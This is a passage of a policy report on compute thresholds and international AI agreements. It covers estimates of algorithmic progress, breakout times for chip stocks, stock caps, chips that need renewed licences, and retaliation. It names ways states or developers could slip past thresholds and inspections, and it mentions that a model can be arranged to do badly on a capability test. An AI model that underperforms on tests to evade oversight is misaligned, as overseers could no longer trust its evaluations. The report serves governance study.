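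Published estimates of g vary widely. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) puts it at about 3. Epoch AI's newsletter post *The least understood driver of AI progress* lists a 2025 estimate of 6 by Ho and others, and the post's author gives a best guess of 10. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher, who helped draft MIRI's agreement, got 16 or 60, depending on how he averaged his data.

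| Estimate | What it covers | g | Time until a fixed threshold is ten times too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3 | 2.1 years |
| Ho and others, 2025 | Mostly pre-training | 6 | 1.3 years |
| Epoch AI's best guess | All training | 10 | 1 year |
| MIRI, median | Includes post-training, 2023–2025 | 16 | 10 months |
| MIRI, weighted average | Includes post-training, 2023–2025 | 60 | Under 7 months |

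### How researchers measured the rates

Ho and colleagues compared 231 language models on how well they predicted text from Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. They began with a scaling law for the loss:

loss = A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and A, B, α and β are constants that they fitted to the data. They then assumed that better methods make each parameter and each word count for more every year, which has the same effect as growing N and D exponentially. Combining the two growth rates gives the saving in compute. In their preferred version, the compute needed halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. That interval corresponds to a g of between 1.8 and 5.3. They left out post-training.

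Scher used a simpler method. He grouped models by their score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and picked out those that had reached a given score with less training compute than any earlier model. For each score, he drew a line through these models to measure how fast the compute needed was falling. The estimates range from a factor of 2 a year at one score to a factor of 30,000 at another, where all the models came out within seven months of each other. The median was 16 and the weighted average 57, which he rounded to 60. He expected a factor of about 20 for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. A fixed threshold might therefore be ten times too high after five months at the fast end of that interval, or after more than three years at the slow end.

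A LessWrong reader objected that *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* owed its results to Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, two models whose developers used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. When Scher removed both, the estimate fell from 57× to 44× per year and the median stayed at 16×, and the reader withdrew the claim. Two of the reader's other objections are harder to answer. Developers increasingly train models for the benchmarks, and newer models "reason" at length before they answer, which uses inference compute in place of training compute. Both make the fall in training compute overstate the real gain in efficiency.

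The lower estimates have problems too. Statistical models like that of Ho and colleagues wrongly assume that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time. An Epoch AI author who worked on some of these estimates reports a critic's argument that correcting this might cut one of the growth rates by as much as a factor of nine. Developers also seldom publish their training compute, and benchmarks become too easy to be useful over long periods. The resulting shortage of data can produce absurd answers. For example, GPT-5 came out a month after xAI's Grok 4, used about a fifth of the training compute and performed about as well. If developers repeated that saving every month, g would be 5^12, or more than 200 million.

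Three well-known figures seem to agree, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because they were produced in different ways. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares the result of Ho and colleagues, which comes from a statistical model of text prediction, with a guess of about 4 by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and a figure of about 3 that Gundlach and others derived from the prices of open models, after allowing for cheaper hardware.

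Estimates of algorithmic progress also depend on which capability is used as the target. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* discusses earlier work on image recognition, which found a 44-fold fall in the compute needed to match a famous 2012 system. Progress looks slow if the target is easy enough that early models could have reached it with a little more compute, and fast if the target is so hard that early methods might have needed an almost unlimited amount. Regulators care most about hard targets, so the low estimates may understate how quickly their thresholds become outdated.

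### Catching up and moving the frontier

Scher measured how quickly developers catch up with a capability that someone has already reached. Catching up is probably faster than progress at the frontier, which is the improvement that better methods would bring to the best models if compute stayed the same. Followers know that the goal is achievable, may know some of the methods, and can train on the output of the model they are chasing. Nobody can measure the frontier rate directly, because that would require knowing what the researchers of 2012 could have done with vastly more compute.

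Which rate of algorithmic progress matters depends on the threshold's purpose. A licence meant to cover every model that could help someone make a biological weapon starts to become outdated at the catch-up rate once one such model exists. A ceiling meant to prevent superintelligence should become outdated more slowly, because nobody has built a superintelligence for others to imitate. Epoch AI notes that if developers have trained models only up to 10^25 FLOP, distillation will let them reproduce those models with less compute but not surpass them with the same 10^25 FLOP. Scher's catch-up estimate of 60× a year is therefore a poor guide to how long Aguirre's ceiling of 10^27 FLOP would last.

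Catching up is a much bigger problem for MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. Even if g were only 3, a permitted run could match either model within 18 months. The drafters accept that models trained at the ceiling when the agreement begins will be more capable than those trained at that scale now, "potentially much more". DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp took an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP in 2025. The reader who criticised Scher's method forecast that by September 2026 someone would match its score with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a third of MIRI's ceiling.

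A cap on compute might itself slow the improvement of algorithms. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports experiments comparing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. A modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If the trend continued, it would be more than 20,000 times as efficient at 10^23 FLOP. On a logarithmic scale, the switch to transformers accounted for 72% of the measured progress, and a better balance between parameters and training text accounted for most of the rest. If this is right, much of the apparent progress from new ideas came from two old ones that became more useful as developers built larger models, and a cap would stop those gains from growing.

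The experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, though, so the figure for 10^23 is extrapolated across five orders of magnitude. They also did not test better training data, which Epoch AI thinks explains much of the recent progress. Models have improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, and a cap on compute would do little to prevent such improvement.

### Gains that a training count misses

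Some methods raise a model's ability without adding much, or anything, to its training compute.

A compute count that includes post-training covers reinforcement learning, but a FLOP of reinforcement learning may add far more ability than a FLOP of pre-training. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the first reasoning models improved on difficult science and mathematics tests about as much as they would have with ten times more training compute. Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024 that post-training was unlikely to let a model skip several generations of scaling. A gain equivalent to ten times the compute does not clearly contradict them, but it could lift a model trained with 10^25 FLOP to a level that used to require 10^26. Companies publish too little about post-training for anyone to say how quickly it is improving.

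*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that a model trained below a threshold could match one above it by using more compute for each answer. In one of its charts, performance kept rising as inference compute grew 10,000-fold. Many techniques stop helping sooner, and a model at GPT-4's level might waste most of a 100,000-fold increase. Extra inference compute is therefore most useful to a developer whose model is already close to the threshold. It also makes every answer expensive, which limits mass use but would not deter someone who needed only a few answers about a weapon.

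Counting inference compute toward the training total would be awkward because the same model would be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another. The paper suggests keeping the 10^26 threshold for training and adding a lower one to catch smaller systems that inference has amplified. Aguirre's speed limit on running models has a similar purpose. Either rule would require inspectors to know how people use a model as well as how its developer trained it.

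DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of the training compute. If the same ratio held today, a developer could copy most of the abilities of a 10^26 FLOP model with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the EU's threshold. The ratio may not hold for much larger models with broader abilities. The American law firm Fenwick notes in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* that the EU could still apply its stricter rules to the distilled model, because the AI Act also lets regulators rely on benchmarks and other indicators.

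Spreading a training run across many sites makes its total FLOP harder to add up, though it does not reduce the total. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* notes that proposals to check cloud customers' identities also rely on thresholds. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required checks only when a customer used enough compute to train a model that the bill covered. Such checks would miss a developer who split a run among many providers, each selling it too little compute to require a check.

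### Hooker's critique and the first-filter defence

Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She led the research arm of Cohere, which builds language models, and Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* turned her essay into advice for policymakers. Cohere has an interest in the outcome, but most of her argument rests on public evidence.

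She gives examples of small models overtaking large ones. On a public leaderboard, the best score by a model with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Meta's Llama-3, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat Falcon, with 180 billion. These comparisons show that parameter count is a bad guide to ability, but parameter count doesn't determine training compute, since a developer can train a small model on far more text.

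Her argument about prediction is stronger. Scaling laws predict a model's loss, but regulators need to know when a dangerous ability will appear. Coding ability has improved predictably across ten orders of magnitude of compute, while other abilities have improved erratically. No government has explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26, and she doubts that the science supports any exact figure. President Biden's order also set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. One model soon used six times that much compute without seeming more dangerous than its predecessors, and a developer could have avoided the lower threshold by keeping biological data below half of the training data.

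Heim and Koessler say Hooker's paper raises real problems but overlooks the limited role they give the threshold, which is only a first filter. They add that compute is harder to manipulate than a test of ability. A developer can arrange for its model to do badly on a test, but using less compute with the same methods produces a weaker model. Better methods do make the threshold less effective, but Heim and Koessler expect this to happen gradually, which would give regulators time to respond.

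Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* argues that a threshold gives developers one more reason to look for efficient methods. That is true, but developers already have much stronger incentives. As the newsletter itself says, start-ups, universities and Chinese companies are short of chips.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* also defends thresholds on the grounds that the most capable language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute, so new dangers should appear there first. GPT-5's performance against Grok 4 weakens the pattern, but a fivefold difference in compute hardly matters when the threshold is well below both models. The argument supports thresholds only as an early warning, because models below the threshold will later gain the same dangerous abilities, and no one is obliged to check them.

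How much algorithmic progress matters depends on what the threshold triggers. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that a duty to register a system with the government has almost no downside, and that compute and cost may be the only workable criteria until public agencies can evaluate models well. Hooker's doubts about exact figures are a much stronger objection to the compute ceilings proposed by Aguirre and MIRI than to a registration requirement.

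*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) also treats thresholds as an initial filter and recommends ways to close their legal gaps. It notes that a group of influential Chinese scholars has also called for compute thresholds, which should make thresholds easier to negotiate.

### Revising the number

If algorithms become g times more efficient each year, regulators would have to change a threshold every ln(2)/ln(g) years to keep it within a factor of two of the right level. That is about every eight months if g is 3, every three months if it is 16, and every two months if it is 60. The annual conference in the 2023 compute-cap treaty would be too slow at any of these rates. The review that Heim and Koessler recommend, at least every couple of months, would just about keep up with the fastest rate. MIRI's draft agreement, under which an official can change the threshold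 immediately, is better suited to a sudden breakthrough. If progress comes in rare jumps, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests, a fixed schedule would be too strict in most years and far too slow in a few.

Regulators may also have reasons to keep the threshold where it is, or even to raise it. Heim and Koessler treat the rate of algorithmic improvement as an upper limit on how fast a threshold would need to fall. If society becomes better at defending itself, for example against AI-assisted hacking, it can tolerate more capable models. Experience may also show that models above the threshold are harmless.

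Regulators' workload is another reason for caution about lowering compute thresholds. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 165 models will exceed the 10^25 FLOP threshold by the end of 2028, that 81 will exceed the 10^26 threshold, and that the number added each year will keep rising. Lowering either threshold would cover many more models.

Hooker proposes a threshold that adjusts itself to keep regulators' workload steady. Regulators would rank each year's models on an index of several measures, including compute, and examine the top 5 to 10%. The EU's poverty line is similar: it is set at 60% of median income, so it rises as incomes do. Heim and Koessler mention a simpler version, set at a tenth of the compute of the largest model so far. Both would help a regulator decide where to send its testers, but neither would work as a ceiling, because there will always be a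 top 10% however safe or dangerous the models are. A licence based on rank would also be hard to apply for, since a developer can't know before training how its model will compare with others that year.

### Where a falling threshold reaches ordinary users

An agreement could instead divide its threshold by an agreed g every year, without waiting for a meeting. This would keep the threshold tied to roughly the same capability, but it would not reduce the compute available to small organisations. At 40% utilisation, sixteen H100s, the most that MIRI's draft would leave off the register, can perform about 2 × 10^23 FLOP in a year. A single H100, which rents for about $16,000 a year, can perform 1.3 × 10^22.

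The table gives the number of years before a falling threshold would reach those amounts.

| g | From 10^26 to 16 H100s | From 10^26 to one H100 | From 10^24 to 16 H100s | From 10^24 to one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.6 | 8.2 | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| 6 | 3.5 | 5.0 | 0.9 | 2.4 |
| 16 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| 60 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 0.4 | 1.1 |

Once the threshold falls below the 16-chip level, a group could do a forbidden run in a year on hardware that inspectors do not track. To prevent that, the register would have to cover smaller and smaller holdings, and at the one-chip level it would include university departments and small businesses that own or rent a single chip. Most home computers have between a third and a tenth of an H100's capacity, so they would reach the threshold seven to 15 months later if g were 6. Faster chips would bring all these dates forward.

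If a threshold starts at 10^26, regulators therefore have a few years in which they can lower it without affecting ordinary users, unless the highest estimates are right. MIRI's threshold starts at 10^24, which leaves almost no room to lower it. MIRI chose that figure partly as a margin against better methods, and at the middle estimates the margin would last about a year.

### Tests of ability and limits on research

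A capability trigger avoids this problem because it covers any model that passes a test for dangerous capabilities, however little compute its developer used. ControlAI's comparison with remote workers and Aguirre's tiers both work this way. But somebody has to test the small models, and under the usual procedure only models above a compute threshold are tested. Regulators could test a sample of the best-scoring small models that developers publish, but they would miss any model that a developer kept secret.

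Another idea is to measure effective compute, which adjusts for better methods:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain

Regulators could adjust a run's compute for algorithmic efficiency, so that 10^25 FLOP with methods ten times as efficient as those of a reference year would count as 10^26. In principle, the threshold would never need to fall with this adjustment. Heim and Koessler advise regulators against it for now. Researchers disagree about which test should define the efficiency gain, nobody can calculate the gain before training, and publishing it would show competitors how good a company's methods are. The range of estimates, from 3 to 60, supports their advice, because a company and its regulator could argue in good faith for figures that differ by a factor of 20.

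The remaining option is to slow algorithmic improvement. The rules in *A Narrow Path* are meant to hold for 20 years. A falling threshold would stay above what 16 H100s can do in a year for that long only if g were at most 1.08 for a threshold starting at 10^24, 1.36 for 10^26, or 1.53 for Aguirre's 10^27. The main estimates are all much higher. Even *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which attributes much of the progress to growing scale, implies a g of 2.23. This is why MIRI's draft restricts research on training methods, and supporters of the compute limits in *AI 2040* can make a similar argument.

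Such limits could plausibly have a large effect. Epoch AI cites an OpenAI researcher's remark that many ideas look good at small scale but fail at large scale, so laboratories need big experiments to find the ones that work. But improving training data may not require experiments that large, and developers would still have every efficient method published before the limits began.

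## Breakout with chips that are already registered

Even with an up-to-date threshold, a regulator would still have to worry about the size of each state's stock of chips. A register does not limit that stock, so a government could report every chip, pass every inspection, and then use them all for a forbidden run. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), which explains how inspectors could verify national accounts of AI chips, describes such accounts as helpful but not sufficient. Some plans even allow large stocks as a reward for compliance. Under Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, as described in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, states that comply are "permitted to accumulate large amounts of compute".

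### How long a forbidden run would take

Breakout time is how long a forbidden run would take on the chips a state already holds:

breakout time = forbidden compute / (number of chips × speed per chip in real use)

Suppose the agreement bans runs above 10^27 FLOP, Aguirre's ceiling. An H100 at 40% utilisation performs 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, so 100,000 of them perform 4 × 10^19 FLOP/s and would reach the ceiling in 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 290 days.

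| H100-equivalents held | Share of the world's estimated stock | Breakout time for 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.5% | 290 days |
| 1 million | 5% | 29 days |
| 10 million | 50% | 3 days |

Epoch AI's estimates imply that China has about two million H100-equivalents, including smuggled chips. By this formula, these chips would finish the run in about two weeks.

The formula leaves out several things that would slow a real breakout. A state's chips sit in many buildings with different owners, and a run spread over distant sites wastes part of their capacity. If it wasted half, the million chips would need 58 days. Chips bought to run models for customers may lack the fast links that training needs. Large runs also crash or go wrong, and developers usually test their methods in smaller experiments before the main run.

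Other simplifications make the formula overestimate how long a breakout would take. A careful government would do its experiments beforehand, in permitted runs. It could also train in 8-bit numbers. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation, which gives about 10^15 FLOP/s per H100, so a million H100s would finish in 12 days. The 29-day figure is therefore a reasonable guide to the scale of the problem but could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three either way.

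Turning the formula round gives the largest stock that is compatible with a chosen breakout time. For one year:

10^27 FLOP / (3.15 × 10^7 seconds × 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s) = about 79,000 H100-equivalents

On the faster assumptions the answer is about 32,000. For a breakout time of one month it is roughly 960,000.

A low legal limit gives an earlier warning but does not lengthen these times. MIRI's ceiling is 10^24 FLOP, which a million H100s would pass in 42 minutes. The state would then have only a model roughly like those of 2024 or 2025. Scher and colleagues instead measure breakout from when a group starts trying to build superintelligence to when it succeeds. If success took 10^27 FLOP, the state would break the rule a thousandth of the way through the run, and the other members would still have nearly a month before it finished.

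### How quickly the time shrinks

Breakout time falls when a state adds chips and also when better algorithms reduce the compute a dangerous model needs. If the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year and the stock grows by a factor of s:

breakout time after t years = breakout time today / (g × s)^t

Ho and colleagues estimate g at about 3, which is at the low end of the published range. If the stock also doubles every year, breakout time falls to a sixth of its length each year.

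| Years from now | 100,000 chips, doubling yearly | 1 million chips, doubling yearly | 79,000 chips, with a fixed cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 290 days | 29 days | 1 year |
| 1 | 48 days | 5 days | 4 months |
| 2 | 8 days | 19 hours | 6 weeks |
| 3 | 32 hours | 3 hours | 2 weeks |

The last column shows that even a strict cap loses its effect if algorithms keep improving. To preserve a year's warning, the parties would have to lower the cap by two-thirds each year, to about 26,000 after one year and 9,000 after two. MIRI's restrictions on research, if they worked, would keep the cap effective for longer, and a research ban would also fail faster without a cap.

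The model in *Agreements Have a Clock* illustrates how growth in the number of chips can undermine an agreement by itself. Two countries pause together, and the one that is behind could secretly resume work. At the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up. Chips keep accumulating, doubling every six months, so by month 24 it would need only 5.74 months. Once the catch-up time falls below 6.89 months, which happens at month 18.9, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than the countries gain by cooperating. Halving the cost of monitoring postpones that date to month 31.8, and doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the first day.

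Those dates rest on assumed national payoffs and an illustrative calibration, so they have little value as forecasts. But the mechanism is plausible, and it is awkward for Plan A, which calls for a five-year pause. At the outset, a follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, which suggests the usual advice to keep the two sides balanced would make this particular problem worse.

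### Noticing, deciding and acting

A breakout time is long enough only if the other members can notice the breach, agree that it is one, and stop the run before it ends. They would notice an open breakout at once, because the inspectors would have been expelled. A secret run at a declared site is harder to detect. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors who work alongside staff, examine the hardware and question employees could make unapproved runs extremely difficult to hide. It compares cheating to a pilot trying to take off without the air-traffic controller noticing. The comparison fits, but it weakens the argument, because a controller who sees an unauthorised take-off can't stop the plane.

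MIRI's draft agreement has the most detailed timetable for responding to a suspected violation. A member that suspects another notifies it, and the other must acknowledge within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the Executive Council can order a challenge inspection, and the host must open the site within 24 hours. This is fast for arms control. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for the explanation alone. But a state with ten million H100-equivalents could finish a run of 10^27 FLOP two days before its explanation was due.

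Because the Council acts by consensus, the United States or China could also veto an inspection of itself or a finding that it had broken the agreement. To avoid this, the draft lets each member act alone in an emergency, and the action is reviewed afterwards. That saves time, but a government would have to decide whether to attack another country's data centres based on its own intelligence.

A late response would achieve very little. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), in which one of the MIRI drafters analyzes how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, points out that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips may run on only a few. The parameters of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable drive. Even a state that regretted its breakout and deleted the model could not prove to other states that it had kept no copy.

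MIRI's draft requires 12 months' notice of withdrawal, while *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* recommends four. The shorter period is meant to leave members free to respond in time if a country outside the agreement suddenly obtains enough chips for a run at the limit and begins building a data centre for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. But a member that already has a large stock of chips does not need to build anything. With more than about 240,000 H100-equivalents, it could start a 10^27 FLOP run without giving notice and finish in under four months.

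### Which proposals limit chip numbers

None of the proposals sets a ceiling on the chips a member state may hold.

| Proposal | Limit on chip numbers |
|---|---|
| Compute-cap treaty | None; states report large concentrations |
| MAGIC | None for members; export controls on states outside |
| A Narrow Path | None nationally; a limit on the speed of each data centre |
| ControlAI's three licences | None; sites above 10^17 FLOP/s need a licence |
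| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | None; states trace chips and inspect sites |
| Keep the Future Human | None for members; export controls on states outside |
| MIRI's draft agreement | Optional limit on yearly production; none on holdings |
| AI 2040's Plan A | None in its chip rules; either government could halt the chips |
| Dean and Larsen's disclosures | None; a limit could apply to the share used for research |
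| Secure Chips Agreement | Only for states that do not meet the agency's standards |

Scholefield and colleagues mention no such ceiling in their account of Bilge's treaty either.

MIRI's optional limit comes closest, but it would not lengthen anyone's breakout time. If production is steady, the stock settles at:

stock = yearly production × working life of a chip

Production at the level the draft envisages would hold the world's stock of chips at or slightly above its present level of about 20 million H100-equivalents. Half of that stock could complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP in three days. The limit would be useful because it would keep new hardware from shortening that time further, but the parties would need a much lower limit to gain months of warning.

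### The case for a stock cap

A stock cap still limits a state after the agreement has broken down. Inspectors, cameras and secure processors all depend to some extent on the host's cooperation, which a state that has decided to break out will withdraw. But it will still lack the chips that the cap kept it from acquiring. If it then tries to buy or make more, it must also find somewhere to put them, which has taken about four months at the fastest so far.

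The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran applied this logic. Iran could keep no more than 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium and could enrich it with only about 5,000 centrifuges. The American government estimated that these limits lengthened the time Iran would need to produce enough material for one bomb from two or three months to at least a year. The negotiators chose the warning time they wanted, then worked out the limits that would provide it. An AI agreement could do the same using numbers from the register.

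A cap should apply to computing power, because a cap on the number of chips would favor whoever had the fastest ones. A cap of 79,000 H100s, at a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s each, is about 7.9 × 10^19 FLOP/s.

### The case against

A country with ten million H100-equivalents would have to give up more than 99% of them to get down to 79,000. At $1.80 an hour each, those chips would rent for roughly $156 billion a year, and the country's companies and citizens would lose most of the AI services they use. The country could keep all ten million and still leave a year's warning only if the forbidden run were 1.3 × 10^29 FLOP, about 126 times Aguirre's ceiling. Setting the limit that high would not help if the danger begins at 10^27 FLOP.

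The Iranian precedent is weaker on this point. Iran could give up most of its enriched uranium and still buy fuel abroad for its power reactor. A country with few chips could also rent AI services from another country, but that country's chips would be capped too. Scher says in his talk that nuclear weapons have a plainly dangerous purpose distinct from nuclear energy, whereas making an AI model more powerful makes it both more useful and more dangerous. Cutting the number of chips therefore reduces both beneficial and dangerous uses.

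Scher and colleagues do not accept this tradeoff, and are optimistic that good verification and the will to enforce it would stop rogue states. But the two governments best placed to break out are the ones that would run the agreement.

Countries would have to agree on how many chips each may have. Equal caps would require the United States to give up its lead, and caps proportional to current holdings would require China to formally accept a permanent disadvantage. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set battleship tonnage for the United States, Britain and Japan in the ratio 5:5:3. Japanese naval officers resented their country's smaller share from the beginning, and Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave.

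Chips are harder to divide among countries than battleships, because one country's company can own chips on another's territory and rent them to customers in a third. Counting chips by location makes sense for breakout, since a government can seize whatever is within its borders. But it would also fill up the allowance of any small country that hosts American data centres. Allies could also pool their chips. Five states with 79,000 each could finish the run in 73 days if they linked the chips efficiently. *How to Catch a GPU* states that it does not assess legal, commercial and sovereignty frictions, so its findings on what inspectors can verify do not settle how to divide chips among countries.

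Caps would have been easier to agree on before companies bought 20 million H100-equivalents. The US Constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation when it takes private property for public use, as MIRI's drafters note in discussing moving chips to monitored sites. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, taking ten million would cost about $310 billion, though older chips should fetch less. Export controls can't solve this problem. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, they depend on being able to verify who uses a chip after its sale and to detect diversion through third countries, but don't provide a way to do either.

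Negotiations could at first make the problem worse. Barnett warns that governments expecting a ban may stockpile chips to keep some outside the monitoring. A government expecting a cap would have an even stronger reason to stockpile, particularly if its share depended on what it held on the day of signature. Negotiators could weaken that incentive by basing shares on holdings at an earlier date, though governments would then argue about the records for that date.

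A cap that gives one month of breakout time instead of one year would meet some of these objections. At a million H100-equivalents each, the United States and China would both keep a useful amount of AI. China would have to give up about half the computing power it seems to have, and the United States would have to give up far more. The agreement would then depend on whether one side could respond to the other's breakout within four weeks.

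### Fewer and larger sites

If the parties will not reduce the number of chips, they can make the chips easier to monitor and disable. This is partly why MIRI's draft would consolidate them at fewer sites. MIRI expects that a party will be less likely to attempt a breakout if it knows a rival can disable those sites.

Concentrating registered chips in a few big buildings makes breakout easier. Chips scattered over hundreds of small sites are hard to use for one large training run, and moving them together removes that obstacle. The parties would have to combine the move with limits on the connections between groups of chips, so that a state would need to rewire the building before starting a large run. Recabling a million chips would take time and would be hard to hide from inspectors on site.

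The draft's commentary also suggests moving key infrastructure to third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if its owner left the agreement. A state would then have less to seize at home but could still buy the same services. The host countries, however, would hold enough chips to break out themselves, and a small host might come under intense pressure from a large neighbour that wanted the chips back.

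### Hardware that needs a renewed licence

Chips could instead stop working unless somebody renewed their permission to run, as under Aguirre's plan. MIRI's draft agreement leaves this out, but its commentary describes a version in which several parties must approve each renewal. If a country withdrew, the others would stop approving renewals, and its chips would shut down when their last permits expired. Another version, closer to the one in Plan A, would let American and Chinese officials permanently disable each other's large clusters.

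The interval between renewals is the most important part of the design, because a state that the others cut off can still compute until its permits expire. The interval therefore has to be shorter than the breakout time. With weekly permits, a million H100-equivalents could do about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP before they stopped, a quarter of the forbidden run. Ten million could do 2.4 × 10^27, more than enough to finish it. Because a cheating state might get close to peak speed, at which ten million chips would finish the run in 28 hours, it would be prudent to require renewal every day or even more often. Each chip would also have to reject permits saved from earlier, or a state could collect them in advance.

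If permits must be renewed daily, a network failure, software fault or trade dispute could shut down the AI systems in a country's hospitals and banks within a day. If every party must sign, any one of them can cause such a shutdown. Requiring only a majority protects against one hostile signatory, but it also lets a group of allies keep renewing permits for a member that has cheated. In an agreement between two countries, a majority is both of them, so either can still block renewal.

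The locks would also have to withstand attack by the state that owns the building. MIRI's drafters rely on a 2024 estimate that locks able to resist a capable state, if that state would face serious consequences when caught, would take two to five years to develop. Less secure versions could be ready within months. Manufacturers would then need more time to build the locks into new chips, though the drafters think engineers could fit them to existing chips in one or two years if the authorities already knew where the chips were. China would have to build the same locks into the chips it makes for itself. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* assumes, pessimistically, that no such system exists when an agreement begins. In that case, it expects great powers to comply mainly to avoid damaging their reputations.

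### Chips that can only run finished models

A state could hold a very large stock of chips without having a short breakout time if most of them could not be used for training. It might hold ten million chips for serving customers and 79,000 for everything else. This would burden ordinary users little compared with a plain cap.

No inference-only chips are ready, and Scher and Thiergart list them among the mechanisms whose development has to begin early. Training and inference use mostly the same arithmetic, so the restriction has to come from something else, such as slow connections between chips or firmware that the owner can't replace. A determined government might remove either restriction. In the meantime, secure processors beside existing chips could limit their connections, and Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in under two years.

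Inference-only hardware would also leave a gap, because AI agents do their research by inference. A country with ten million such chips could use them for a great deal of AI research, then run the final training on the few chips that allow it. Breakout time for the run itself would still be a year, but the research would reduce the compute the run needs.

### The threat of retaliation

MIRI's draft would deter a breakout with "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. Except in emergencies, members would first try sanctions, visa bans and the UN Security Council. A breakout that takes three days, or even 29, is presumably always an emergency, so these milder steps would rarely have time to work, though they might under a one-year cap.

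The draft's precedents are the computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, reportedly the work of the United States and Israel, and the air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Iran could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, but the United States and China could, and their chips matter most here. Under the draft, members would agree not to treat a justified strike as a provocation, but a government that had just broken the treaty's central rule would be unlikely to feel bound by that promise.

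A rival afraid to attack could start a forbidden run of its own. It would finish at about the same time only if it had about as many chips. A government relying on this threat would therefore have a reason to keep buying chips, and every purchase would shorten the warning time the other side could expect.

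## Which states would have to join, and what would hold them to it

Stock caps and hardware locks bind only the states that sign. A licensing regime could work without most governments, but it needs the states that host frontier developers and the states that make the chips.

The developers are based mainly in the United States and China. Google DeepMind is based in Britain, and Mistral, a smaller developer, is based in France. If China stayed out, American companies waiting for licences would lose ground to Chinese ones and press Washington to leave the agreement.

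The chipmakers' cooperation is the main way to slow down a state that refuses to join. The few firms the supply chain depends on are in Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and the United States. If all four countries took part, a country without chip factories could add to its stock only by smuggling. Withholding chips would do little to stop a state that already has enough for a forbidden run.

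Taiwan would be hard to fit into a treaty because China claims it as a province and it is not a member of the United Nations. But the IAEA has inspected Taiwan's nuclear sites for decades under special agreements, so the legal problem can be worked around. The political problem is that registering chips from the factory onward would require TSMC to admit inspectors from a body that China helped to run.

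| Proposal | States it needs at the start | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Compute-cap treaty | Any two | May ratify later |
| MAGIC | The United States and China, with a few supporters | May join; chip export controls on those that stay out |
| A Narrow Path | None by name; each state begins with its own law | An agency later checks every member |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | At least the United States and China | May sign |
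| Keep the Future Human | The United States, then China and other states with advanced chip factories | Export restrictions on those that stay out |
| MIRI's draft agreement | The United States and China | May join; chip exports to non-members normally refused |
| AI 2040's Plan A | The United States and China | Most countries join within about a year |
| Secure Chips Agreement | The states that supply chips | Chips only for states that meet the agency's standards |

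Five of the eight proposals depend on both the United States and China. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement could start without China, which would make it easier to begin but leave out the second-largest AI power.

### Certification and trade exclusion

A chip embargo puts little pressure on a state that makes its own chips. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes adding pressure through trade. An International AI Organization would set minimum standards and certify countries whose laws and regulators meet them, while national regulators would oversee the companies. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell AI chips to those countries.

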